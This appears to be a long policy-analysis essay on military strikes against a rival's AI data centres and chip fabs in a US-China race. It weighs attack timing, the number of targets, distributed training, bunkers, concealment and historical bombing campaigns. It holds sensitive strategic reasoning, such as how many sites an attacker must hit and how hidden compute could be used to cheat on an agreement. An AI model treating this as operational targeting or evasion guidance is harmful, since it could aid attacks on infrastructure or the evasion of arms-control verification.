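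The war in the Gulf is a mild test of how investors react to attacks on data centres. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), written for investors, warned that trillions of dollars of data-centre investment now carried growing security risks. EnterpriseAM, however, found that work on the region's big AI projects had generally continued. Those investors had seen a handful of drones damage cloud sites, not an enemy destroy 90% of a country's AI compute, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would react to the attacks in the model.

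The victim could not easily speed up its recovery by buying more chips than it had planned. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on new AI compute, and that manufacturers need years to add capacity. After an attack on American data centres, the owners could order more chips, but they would mostly be bidding against each other for the same supply. The United States could divert chips from foreign buyers. China has fewer options because it gets so much of its compute through smuggling, which Washington would presumably try harder to stop during a war.

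The three-year ceiling on late attacks assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms faster and faster. Many researchers dispute this assumption. A project in the middle of an explosion would make so much progress each month that losing most of its chips would delay it relatively little. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and finds that slower growth in compute causes longer delays for more demanding tasks and for higher standards of reliability. If that is closer to the truth, losing compute late in the race could delay a rival by more than three years. An attack would also reduce the number of automated researchers, since they run on chips too.

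The model counts only the loss of chips, not damage to the victim's power supply or the loss of its engineers. Damage to the grid or the loss of many specialists would lengthen the delays, since new chips are useless without electricity and people who know how to run them. Even an attack on data centres alone would kill some staff and wreck transformers that take years to replace. Leaving out these losses makes the model understate the delay an attack of a given size would cause. However, the model also assumes that the attack destroys every target, which overstates the delay.

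### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

The number of targets depends on how concentrated the compute is. The author extrapolates current trends to a future in which most of it is in very large clusters. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives this some support, because the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so the largest site's computing power is probably growing faster than the world's total.

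At present, several dozen targets look like too few for the larger attacks. In September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the United States has three quarters of the world's AI compute, 90% of the American share is about two thirds of the world total, far more than those 86 sites hold even if all of them were American. They may not be the 86 largest, so the number of targets needed could be somewhat lower than these figures suggest. But an attacker aiming for 90% would probably still have to hit well over a hundred sites today, and the smaller ones, left until last, would each add little to the compute destroyed.

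That is a serious difficulty for China, which is much less able than the United States to strike across an ocean. The model's author considers a surprise Chinese attack on this scale almost infeasible. China would also lose its supply of smuggled Nvidia chips if it hit the factories that make them.

An American attack on Chinese compute may be easier than the reverse, because China has much less of it, but that depends on how many sites hold it. At the end of 2025 all of China's AI compute amounted to roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. At one point, the largest American site known to Epoch AI had about 700,000. A country with a tenth of the compute does not necessarily have a tenth of the sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If most Chinese sites are that small or smaller,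 an attacker would need to find and hit many of them. The model's author acknowledges that Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters are sparse, so the claim that China has far fewer targets is less certain than the claim that it has far less compute.

The number of targets also affects whether a government would dare to attack. A strike on one or two buildings could be presented as limited and followed by an offer to negotiate, but a strike on dozens of sites in the home territory of a nuclear power would look like the start of a general war. The author notes that an attack would be much easier to contemplate if hitting a few targets could gain several years, but the model does not produce that result.

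### Early attacks and late evidence

Attacks on fabs cause the most delay when they come early. Attacks on data centres lose their value more slowly, but they become harder to carry out over time. Suppose an attacker can destroy a fixed number of chips, equal to 90% of the rival's stock today, and the rival would need 8 months to replace them. If the attacker waits a year while the stock grows to 2.5 times its size, the same number of chips is only 36% of the total, and the rival replaces them in 4 months.

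Waiting can shorten the delay an attack causes, even if the attacker's strength grows as fast as the rival's stock of compute. Gan describes a final stretch of 18 months, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the developer is only halfway after 15 months. Gan did not study attacks, but his equation can be used to estimate their effect. If an attack at the start removes 90% of the developer's compute and of all its later chips, the 18 months become 33, a delay of 15 months. The same attack at the halfway point causes a delay of only 5 months, because only three of the 18 months remained. If later chips arrive on schedule, the delay is about two months whether the attack comes at the start or at the halfway point.

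The evidence that might justify an attack is weakest years in advance, when a government would have only forecasts, and experts' forecasts differ by decades. A leader who bombed another country's factories because of a forecast might start a war to prevent something that would never have happened, or would have happened twenty years later.

Supporters of MAIM hope that a visible threshold will solve this problem. MIRI quotes a proposal to draw the red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Its proponent expects this stage to last for months and to be noticeable and open to sabotage. A few months may be enough to detect the fleet and attack it. But destroying fabs would achieve little by then, and a single attack on data centres would delay the developer by only weeks or months.

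The threshold may also be hard to recognise from outside. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by what it would cost at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A nervous rival could take this as the beginning of automated research, but it could equally be the result of giving employees a useful tool with no limit on its use.

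A government could strike when it sees an earlier sign, such as the construction of an unusually large cluster. It would run a greater risk of being wrong, but it would gain more time from the same attack and have fewer sites to hit. If it waits for proof, a single strike will gain it very little time, and it will have to keep bombing new data centres for as long as it wants the delay to last.

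## Hiding, hardening and dispersing compute

The model of strikes on the United States and China assumes that the attacker destroys every target. A government that expected such an attack would try to prevent this by spreading its chips over many sites, protecting the sites, or keeping their locations secret. Each measure costs money or reduces efficiency, and the three partly conflict. For example, fifty sites are harder to keep secret than one, and digging a bunker takes years of work that satellites can see.

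### Training one model at many sites

Spreading chips out helps a developer only if the chips can still work on the same model. The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of training data to calculate a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's weights. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them, apply the same corrections to every copy and start the next batch.

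This exchange limits how far apart the sites can be, because signals take time to travel and cables carry a limited amount of data per second. In ordinary training, every site waits until the exchange is complete, so one slow or broken site holds up all the others. Some other ways of dividing the work need so much communication that developers use them only within one part of a building.

Developers already train across several buildings, mainly because no single location can supply enough power. Google trained an early Gemini model across multiple sites, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used 16,000 chips in one building for Llama 3 and more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Only 11.3% of the network traffic passed between buildings. But those buildings were fairly close together, so they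 may have shared a regional power grid. Meta expects future runs to link regions more than 200 kilometres apart, and has built a test network with up to 500 kilometres of fibre. In tests and simulations, choosing a better way to divide the work sped up training by as much as 65%, so how much distance slows training depends heavily on software.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a much larger hypothetical case, a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, so the sites would have to exchange gradients within 250 milliseconds to add no more than 5% to the training time, or five days to a 100-day run. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion weights takes roughly another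 200 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

No developer is known to have trained a model this way on such a scale. Epoch AI mentions a smaller test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

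### Training with fewer exchanges

Another method, called DiLoCo, needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their updates. In a newer version from Google DeepMind, the sites don't have to wait for each other. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

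*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) simulates training on 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so that some chip fails about every half minute. With the chips divided into eight independent groups, the system did 88% of the work it could have done without failures. A conventional system that can drop broken chips and carry on reached 58%, and one that has to stop for each failure reached 27%. Training also continued when a whole group disappeared.

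Splitting a training run across several sites would greatly reduce what an attacker gains by destroying one of them. Suppose a 100-day run uses eight equal sites and an attack destroys one at the end of day 50. The other seven need 57 days to finish the work, so the run ends a week late even if the developer has no spare cluster.

The evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, more than 160 times as many as the 12-billion-parameter model. The simulated failures were also random faults in single chips, but an attack could destroy several sites at once and damage the connections between the remaining ones.

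Estimates differ on how much efficiency a developer loses by exchanging data less often. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight cuts effective compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss grows by the same factor with every further eightfold increase, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single one. In the DeepMind tests, training with eight groups scored within about half a point of conventional training on text benchmarks. This suggests that Epoch AI's estimate is too pessimistic for eight sites, although benchmark averages can hide a small loss.

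Volunteers who pool their computers over the internet are much further from the frontier. In late 2025, their largest models had been trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading ones. Epoch AI thinks volunteers could in principle train a frontier model but are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government can avoid that problem by linking existing data centres.

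Newer kinds of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many solutions, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. Distant sites can generate the solutions using a slightly outdated copy of the model. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated solutions used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights.

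Companies keep building giant campuses, which would be odd if dispersal had only small drawbacks. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes their preference as a sign that distance still substantially reduces efficiency. Epoch AI points to other drawbacks, such as extra engineering, permits in many places, and the risk that a future training method will need faster communication. These are good reasons for a company to avoid dispersal in peacetime, but a government that expected missiles would probably accept much larger losses, as Germany did when it dispersed its aircraft factories in 1944.

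Dispersed training would also make it easier to centralise compute, since a government could assign chips to its leading project without moving them. The DeepMind team mixed two generations of Google chips in one run. The faster groups of chips got well ahead of the slower ones, but the results matched those of a run in which every group waited for the slowest. The team did not try to mix Google's chips with Nvidia's, which would be harder.

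### Bunkers, air defence and spare power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument against hardening in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They claim that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. They expect the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. Enlarging the bunker would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Being underground would not protect the site from hackers or disloyal staff either, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the owner values.

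The figures on time and cost are unsourced. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. If the time figures are right, a project that takes two years above ground would take six to ten underground. Even if the power capacity of the largest site doubled only every 20 months, half its recent pace, it would be 12 times as large after six years. The owner of a bunker could replace old chips with more efficient ones, but the bunker's power supply and cooling would still limit how many it could run. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt bunker would have to remove about a gigawatt of heat.

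A state that believed its survival was at stake would probably pay the several hundred billion dollars that protection might cost, which is less than AI companies and their suppliers now spend in a year. Time is a greater difficulty, because a bunker that takes eight years to build is of little use to a government in a race that might end within five.

A government could save time by using existing underground space. Lefdal, a commercial data centre in a former mine on the Norwegian coast, opened in 2017 and cools its machines with water from a fjord. Its capacity is only a fraction of that of the largest AI sites, but a government need not bury everything. If it kept 10% of its compute underground and an attack destroyed 90% of the rest, it would have 19% left, compared with 10% if everything had been above ground. Assuming that compute would otherwise have grown 2.5 times a year, and that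 the attack reduced later compute by the same proportion, this would cut the delay from 30 months to 22. An even smaller bunker could keep copies of a finished model running.

Air defence is quicker to install than a bunker. A battery of American Patriot missiles costs roughly $1 billion, or about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. Ukraine has reported shooting down Russian Kinzhal missiles with Patriots since 2023, so at least some hypersonic missiles can probably be stopped. However, the supply of batteries and interceptors is limited, and cities, airports and army bases also need them. Dispersing chips makes them harder to defend this way, because a few batteries can protect one campus but 23 sites would need dozens. Even a defence that stops most missiles may let through enough to wreck a building.

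A second power supply would protect a site against blackouts, but for the largest sites it may take years to arrange. Epoch AI found that American requests for grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Owners can generate their own power instead, as xAI did at first in Memphis, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI site that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid. Smaller sites can get a second supply more easily, which is another advantage of dispersal.

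### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is very hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find sites through news reports and satellite images, then study permits, company statements and more images to estimate each site's power, compute and cost. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by FAS, recommends images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

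Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how analysts can study a data centre whose owner publishes little. They can roughly estimate how much power a building can use from its cooling equipment, and turning fans suggest that the building is operating. About 20 months passed between the first clearing of land and the opening of the first building, which gave anyone watching a long warning. The number of chips is less certain, since analysts have to infer it from the power supply, company statements and the kinds of chip the owner could have obtained. Images don't show what the chips are calculating, so seeing a site is much easier than judging whether dangerous progress is under way there.

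Analysts can use chip purchases to estimate a country's total compute but not to locate it, and the smuggled part of China's compute leaves few records. If China is thought to have obtained far more chips than analysts can find in known buildings, the rest may be in secret sites or warehouses, or the estimate may be too high.

Public trackers of AI data centres have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database in November 2025 that covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%. Most of the remaining compute is probably in sites that the trackers have not yet studied rather than in secret ones. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts, and some are below 50 megawatts. Intelligence agencies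 have better satellites, as well as spies and intercepted messages, so they can presumably find even smaller sites.

### How many sites China has

Public counts of Chinese sites differ widely because they count different things. Globaia's *The Build-out* says the Epoch AI data include only three because they reflect what outsiders can verify, not where China is building. Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) reports that in 2023 China had 633 large data centres of all kinds and 14 national supercomputing centres. It also lists 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the Chinese term for sites built for AI. This is probably the most useful official figure.

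The number has grown since. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* reports that China announced more than 500 new data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished over 150 by the end of 2024, though this is a company blog post and so a weak source. China therefore probably has AI chips at well over 100 sites, but many must be small. Huawei's site at Horinger held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, and 25 sites of that size could hold all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025, about 2 million H100-equivalents.

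The sites are also far apart. A Chinese government programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has eight national hubs. Four are near the big eastern cities and in Sichuan, and four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power are cheaper. Introl relays a claim that a 2,000-kilometre Chinese network lets distant centres work together at 98% efficiency. Even if true, this wouldn't show that anyone has trained a leading model over the network.

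### How small a site can be and still matter

A small site can now carry out a training run that only the leading laboratories could manage a few years ago. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took, so one seventieth of the site would be enough for one run. If the site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure for the largest at the time, that share would be roughly 4,300, which would use less than 10 megawatts. A site of that size could pass for an ordinary data centre from outside.

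Leading models now take far more compute to train than GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so one hidden site of this size would hardly affect a race between great powers. A hundred such sites would have a combined capacity of one gigawatt. If each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, training across a hundred sites would take about 2.5 times as much compute as training at one, so together they would match a single site of 400 megawatts. A programme that size could still be dangerous, particularly if the rest of the world had agreed to stop.

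The government could avoid most of that loss by linking the sites with dedicated fibre, but laying thousands of kilometres would attract attention. A hundred sites would also need thousands of staff, any of whom might reveal them. The hidden part of a programme would therefore probably be a reserve, or a way to cheat on an agreement, while most of the compute stayed in large, visible buildings.

### Remote sites and hidden ones

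Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments place large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a rival could attack them without killing large numbers of people. They call this "city avoidance". To keep data centres open to attack, they also suggest formal understandings that neither side will fortify them. These would follow the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because each feared that a well-defended rival might strike first. Rivals could also ask for inspections, so that they would not bomb a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

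Building data centres in remote places would save lives in an attack. But an attacker who expects few deaths may be more willing to attack, so a government that wants to protect its programme has an incentive to put its chips near people whom an enemy would hesitate to kill. It will therefore probably accept remote, unprotected sites only if its rival does the same. Cheap land and power already draw some developers to remote places, so remote siting may be easier to agree on than a ban on bunkers, which both sides would have to verify.

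Hiding chips raises the number of buildings an attacker has to hit. Suppose a rival trains its model at 20 equal sites and the attacker knows where they are. To destroy 90% of the compute, the attacker has to hit 18. If the rival has hidden the 20 in a group of 100 similar buildings and the attacker can't tell them apart, it has to hit about 90, of which 72 do ordinary work for banks, shops or hospitals. Many governments would give up, which is what the rival wants, but one that thought its survival was at stake might bomb all 100.

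Secrecy can also make a rival more afraid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the risks of a race, and think it especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Such a promise is harder to believe from a state that hides its data centres. Rumours of a bunker could also frighten a rival, and would give it a reason to strike before the bunker was finished.

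A defender that hides its data centres still needs chips from factories, which are too large to conceal and too dependent on clean air and steady power to bury easily. An attacker that can't find the data centres may bomb the factories instead, but it would have to do so years in advance to delay the rival's programme much.

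## What the bombing of industry has achieved in past wars

A government that bombed a rival's chip factories would be acting on a theory from the 1930s. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army trained its air officers, taught that a modern economy depends on a few key industries, and that bombers could stop the rest by destroying them. One of their examples was a 1936 flood in Pittsburgh that closed a factory making a spring for aircraft propellers, and so delayed deliveries of finished aircraft. On this theory, a good target makes something that many other industries need, that few plants produce, and that nobody can quickly replace or do without.

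One company makes most of the advanced AI chips, so they seem to fit that description, as ball bearings seemed to in 1943.

### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Almost everything with an engine needs ball bearings, and plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's. The best-known study of the raids there is by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), whose summary report on Europe first appeared in September 1945. The Survey's staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred factories, towns and other sites, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders.

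On 17 August 1943, the Americans attacked Schweinfurt with 200 bombers and lost 36. In September the town made 35% as many bearings as before the raid. If plants elsewhere kept working normally, Germany lost about a third of its bearing supply. On 14 October the Americans sent another 228 bombers. German fighters and guns brought down 62 and damaged 138 more. The Americans could not keep losing a quarter of their bombers on each mission, so they stopped flying that deep into Germany without escort fighters and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

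During those months, a German official with unlimited priority over workers and materials began to disperse the industry. He had machines to move because the raids had damaged them much less than the buildings. Engineers redesigned weapons to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The bombers returned in 1944, but by the autumn output had recovered to its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

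Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that steady attacks on the bearing plants would have halted arms production within four months. Nobody can test this claim. The Americans would have needed longer-range escort fighters to keep attacking, and these began to arrive only in December. By the time there were enough of them, Germany was well into dispersing its bearing production.

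Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In late February 1944 and the weeks that followed, American bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the German air force received more new planes in March than in January. It received 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. German industry had a lot of spare capacity, because many factories had been working only one shift a day. The raids helped defeat the German air force mainly by forcing its fighters to come up and defend the factories. American escorts shot down many of them, and Germany found it harder to replace experienced pilots than planes.

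A chipmaker would lack two of these advantages. A fab's machines are more delicate and far more expensive than its building, and the chip industry has very little spare capacity. A bombed fab would therefore probably recover more slowly than Schweinfurt did.

### The oil campaign of 1944

Germany had little crude oil of its own. Thirteen large synthetic-fuel plants and three small ones were its main source of fuel and its only source of aviation petrol. American bombers first attacked these plants on 12 May 1944, and by July the Allies had hit every major one.

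The plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the attacks began. They produced 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, 95% less than before the attacks. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, then recovered slightly at the end of the year.

The Germans assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairs and worked as hard as they had at Schweinfurt, but this time the bombers returned whenever a plant was running again. The Survey's record of Leuna, the largest plant, illustrates how little any one raid achieved.

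| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | Production restarted | Output before the next heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | after about 10 days | partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 35% by 27 July |
| Seven attacks from 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28% by 20 November |

The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it. From the first attack to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9% of capacity. If the Allies had stopped after the first raid, as they did for a time after the second raid on Schweinfurt, Leuna would have been partly working again within two weeks.

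Oil was a better target than bearings partly because the Allies bombed it repeatedly. The synthetic oil plants were also huge and complicated, so the Germans could not easily break them up and move them, and their programme to do so was unfinished when the war ended. Engineers could not redesign a fighter to fly without petrol, and stocks were small. From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months its reserves had practically run out. The air force cut pilot training to save fuel, and in early 1945 the Red Army overran 1,200 German tanks on the Vistula that had no petrol. The loss of Romania, a major supplier that Soviet troops occupied in August 1944, also contributed to the shortage.

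The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that no single attack had permanently knocked out an indispensable industry. It also thought the Allies had missed a good target in Germany's power stations, which they left largely alone, partly because they believed the country could make up for losses in one region by sending power from another. The Survey found that it could not, and that 45 large stations provided almost 40% of generating capacity. The Allies never tested whether attacking the stations would have worked, but secret German minutes record officials' fear that their enemies would discover the weakness. Anyone choosing targets in a rival's AI industry could also misjudge how well the rival can make up for losses, particularly if it gets many of its chips by smuggling.

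### Olson on substitution

The American economist Mancur Olson used Germany's recovery to question the idea of an essential industry, an argument the economic historian Mark Harrison sets out in a column for VoxEU. Germany kept up its war production by giving up other things that mattered less. Some economic models used to choose targets, such as Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, left out this kind of substitution. They used a fixed recipe for every product, with a set number of bearings in each aircraft, which implied that losing its bearings would cripple an economy.

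Olson later asked how Britain, which depended more on trade than any other country, had survived the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars. Britain needed food, for example, but it could do without many uses of imported food. When imports fell in the world wars, British farmers ploughed up pasture to grow wheat and potatoes, which feed many more people per hectare than cattle do, so people ate less meat but did not starve.

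Centralising compute relies on the same principle. After an attack, a government could take chips from video recommendations, advertising and casual chatbot questions long before its leading AI project ran short. Owners could also keep old accelerators they would normally scrap, though they would pay more for electricity.

The inputs to chipmaking are harder to replace. SMIC has shown that older lithography machines can only partly substitute for EUV. An accelerator can use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, but the processor then spends much of its time waiting for data. Nothing fully replaces a leading-edge fab and the engineers who know how to run it. A country that lost both would have to make do with worse chips for years.

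Econlib's *War and the Economic Concept of Substitution* applies Olson's kind of reasoning to export controls. It argues that a country which loses an input will usually find a substitute and carry on, with higher costs or lower output. Substitution helps a country that only has to survive more than it helps one in a race. Britain needed only enough food to keep fighting, whereas an AI programme that uses chips half as good as its rival's may well lose its lead.

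Losing production would also hurt the defender less with chips than with oil, because a chip lasts for several years while fuel is used up when it is burned. An AI programme that lost its fabs would stop growing but would not collapse as Germany's fuel supply did.

Substitution eventually reaches a limit. Harrison and Voth found that the German economy did break down, but that this took the Allies far more time and effort than they had expected. By then German civilians had little left to give up. A government that had already centralised its compute would similarly have little left to divert from other uses.

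### When bombing makes a government give in

An attacker needs the rival's consent if the aim is for the rival to abandon its AI programme, but not if the aim is only delay. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) studies when bombing makes a government change its behaviour. Pape calls this coercion, and Schelling called it compellence.

Pape, a political scientist, distinguishes four strategies. Punishment hurts civilians until they or their government can bear no more. A risk strategy starts with light damage and gradually increases it, so that the victim gives in for fear of what will follow. Decapitation targets leaders and their communications. Denial prevents the victim's military plan from working, so that further resistance looks pointless. Hitting one data centre and threatening to hit ten more would be a risk strategy, and killing the leaders of an AI project would be a form of decapitation.

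Denial, which means thwarting the enemy's military strategy, had by far the best record in the 40 cases Pape examined, which run from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Governments conceded in 14 of the 17 cases (82%) where their military strategy was highly vulnerable, and in 2 of the other 23 (9%). The vulnerability of civilians made much less difference. Governments conceded in half the cases where it was high and in a third of the others, and this gap disappears if the four cases involving nuclear weapons are left out.

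These figures give less support to bombing fabs or data centres than they first appear to, because by denial Pape mainly means defeating armies that are trying to take or hold territory. In his 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil*, he calls strategic bombing a marginal tool. He thinks air power works best against troops in the field, when an opposing army forces them either to gather, which lets aircraft destroy them, or to scatter, which lets soldiers defeat them. He also warns that successful coercion usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to the end.

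The Survey called Allied air power decisive in Western Europe, while Pape counts the bombing of Germany as a failure of coercion. Both judgements can be correct, because the bombing helped the Allied armies win, but the German government did not surrender until those armies had overrun most of the country.

War on the Rocks discusses some of Pape's many critics. John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who helped to plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, complained that Pape undervalued decapitation and concentrated too much on armies, when many conflicts are about more than territory. This objection matters here because an AI race is one of those conflicts. Barry Watts thought Pape's account of war was too linear and left too little room for chance and friction. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman pointed to a newer case, the 1999 war over Kosovo, in which Serbia gave up the province after 78 days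 of bombing and before any NATO ground invasion. Pape answers that Serbia probably gave in because it expected an invasion, but he concedes that Kosovo is the one case in a century in which punishing civilians may have worked.

In *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, Mendes (2019) asks whether coercion differs from war at all. It is also hard to decide what counts as success. Mueller points out in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power* that the coerced side often meets some demands and refuses others, so a simple count of wins and losses can mislead.

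A later statistical study, Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), supports Pape's main result. It covers every attempt at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) reports that 19 of the study's 53 cases (36%) succeeded. Horowitz and Reiter used a probit model, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of success. Military vulnerability raised that probability, but civilian vulnerability and the victim's type of government had no detectable effect. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

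With only 53 cases, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it provides little evidence about threats that worked so quietly that nobody recorded them. Still, the result about leadership suggests that governments resist harder when they have more to lose. Mueller likewise writes that almost nothing will persuade most states to give up their sovereignty or survival. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide its survival would probably resist a demand to stop building it in much the same way.

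Mueller also separates coercion from pure destruction, which removes a capability without trying to change anyone's mind. His example is Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. Bombing a data centre only to delay a rival by a year would also be destruction, so the low success rate for coercion does not directly apply. That rate becomes relevant once the rival starts to rebuild, because the attacker must then either destroy the new data centre or persuade the rival to stop.

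### Targets and aims in Vietnam

Pape distinguishes between how efficiently an air force destroys its targets and how much the destruction serves the attacker's political aims. In 1945 American firebombing of Japanese cities seemed a great success because anyone could measure the burnt area. He argues that the firebombing made little difference to the outcome, since a naval blockade had already shut down Japan's main industries.

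Vietnam is the best-known example of bombing that destroyed its targets without achieving its aim. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, mainly to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The bombers destroyed more than half of the North's oil storage, power stations and major bridges, but the insurgency continued.

Bombing oil supplies failed in North Vietnam, although oil had been the best target in Germany. In the summer of 1966 American aircraft destroyed most of North Vietnam's large storage tanks within weeks. But the North had already put much of its fuel in drums and small tanks around the country, and could import more from the Soviet Union. It also needed very little fuel, because the guerrillas in the South fought without battle tanks or aircraft. By American estimates they required only a few dozen tons of supplies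 a day from outside.

In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with a conventional army and hundreds of tanks. The United States responded with two more bombing campaigns against the North, Linebacker I and then, in December, Linebacker II. Hanoi signed a peace agreement in January 1973. Pape considers this a modest success. The targets were much the same as before and the bombing killed fewer civilians, but this time the North was using a strategy that air power could defeat.

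Others disagree about which bombing brought about the agreement. Air & Space Forces Magazine says Linebacker II forced North Vietnam back to negotiations. Haun and Jackson, in *Breaker of Armies*, think both Linebacker campaigns mattered much less than air attacks on the invading army and the supply routes close behind it. Their account fits Pape's theory better than his own example does, because it credits the attacks that most directly stopped the invasion. The United States had also reduced its demands, and the agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, which they conquered two years later.

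An AI programme that is still training its most important model needs a great deal of equipment, as the North Vietnamese army did in 1972. Once the model is finished and copied, the programme is more like the Viet Cong guerrillas of 1966, who could do a lot with few supplies.

### Power stations in Ukraine and refineries in Russia

Russia began mass attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022. In the spring and summer of 2024 alone, Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half its peak demand the previous winter. It managed with planned blackouts, private generators, imported electricity and constant repairs, for which other countries donated transformers and spare parts. Its nuclear power stations supplied more than half of the remaining electricity. Ukrainian factories, many of them small and scattered, still made over a million drones in 2024.

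Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid have caused great hardship, especially in winter, and Ukraine has had to spend money and use air-defence missiles to protect the grid. But years of repeated attacks have not made Ukraine give in. Ukraine has been able to draw on help from countries that Russia did not bomb. In 1944, by contrast, the Allies also bombed the Romanian refineries that supplied Germany, and Soviet troops then occupied Romania.

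Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian oil refineries, which grew quickly from early 2024, looks more like the oil campaign of 1944. By late 2025 it had at times disabled perhaps a fifth of Russia's refining capacity. Russia restricted petrol exports, and some regions ran short. Yet Russia refined only a few per cent less oil that year, because refiners used spare units and repaired damaged ones. Russia could also export the crude oil it could not refine. Ukraine hit several refineries repeatedly, but its drones carry far smaller loads than the bombers that attacked Leuna.

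Neither campaign had ended the war by October 2026, when Ukraine struck the Yandex data centres. Each may have weakened the other side's forces, but the effect is hard to measure while the fighting continues.

### Returning to the target

An attacker who wants to hold back a rival's AI programme would have to keep attacking the same targets, as the Allies did at Leuna. The heaviest attack in the model of strikes on the United States and China also depends on repeated strikes. If a rival had 100 important sites and could restart each within three months of an attack, keeping them all shut would take about 400 successful attacks a year. If each attack caused damage that took a year to repair, 100 a year would be enough, but that is still about two a week for as long as the attacker wants the delay to last.

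Precise weapons make each attack easier. In the Second World War, only about 20% of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets in Germany fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A few accurate missiles can now do what once took hundreds of aircraft. But the rival can still shoot down some of the missiles, and between attacks it can repair the damage or disperse its chips.

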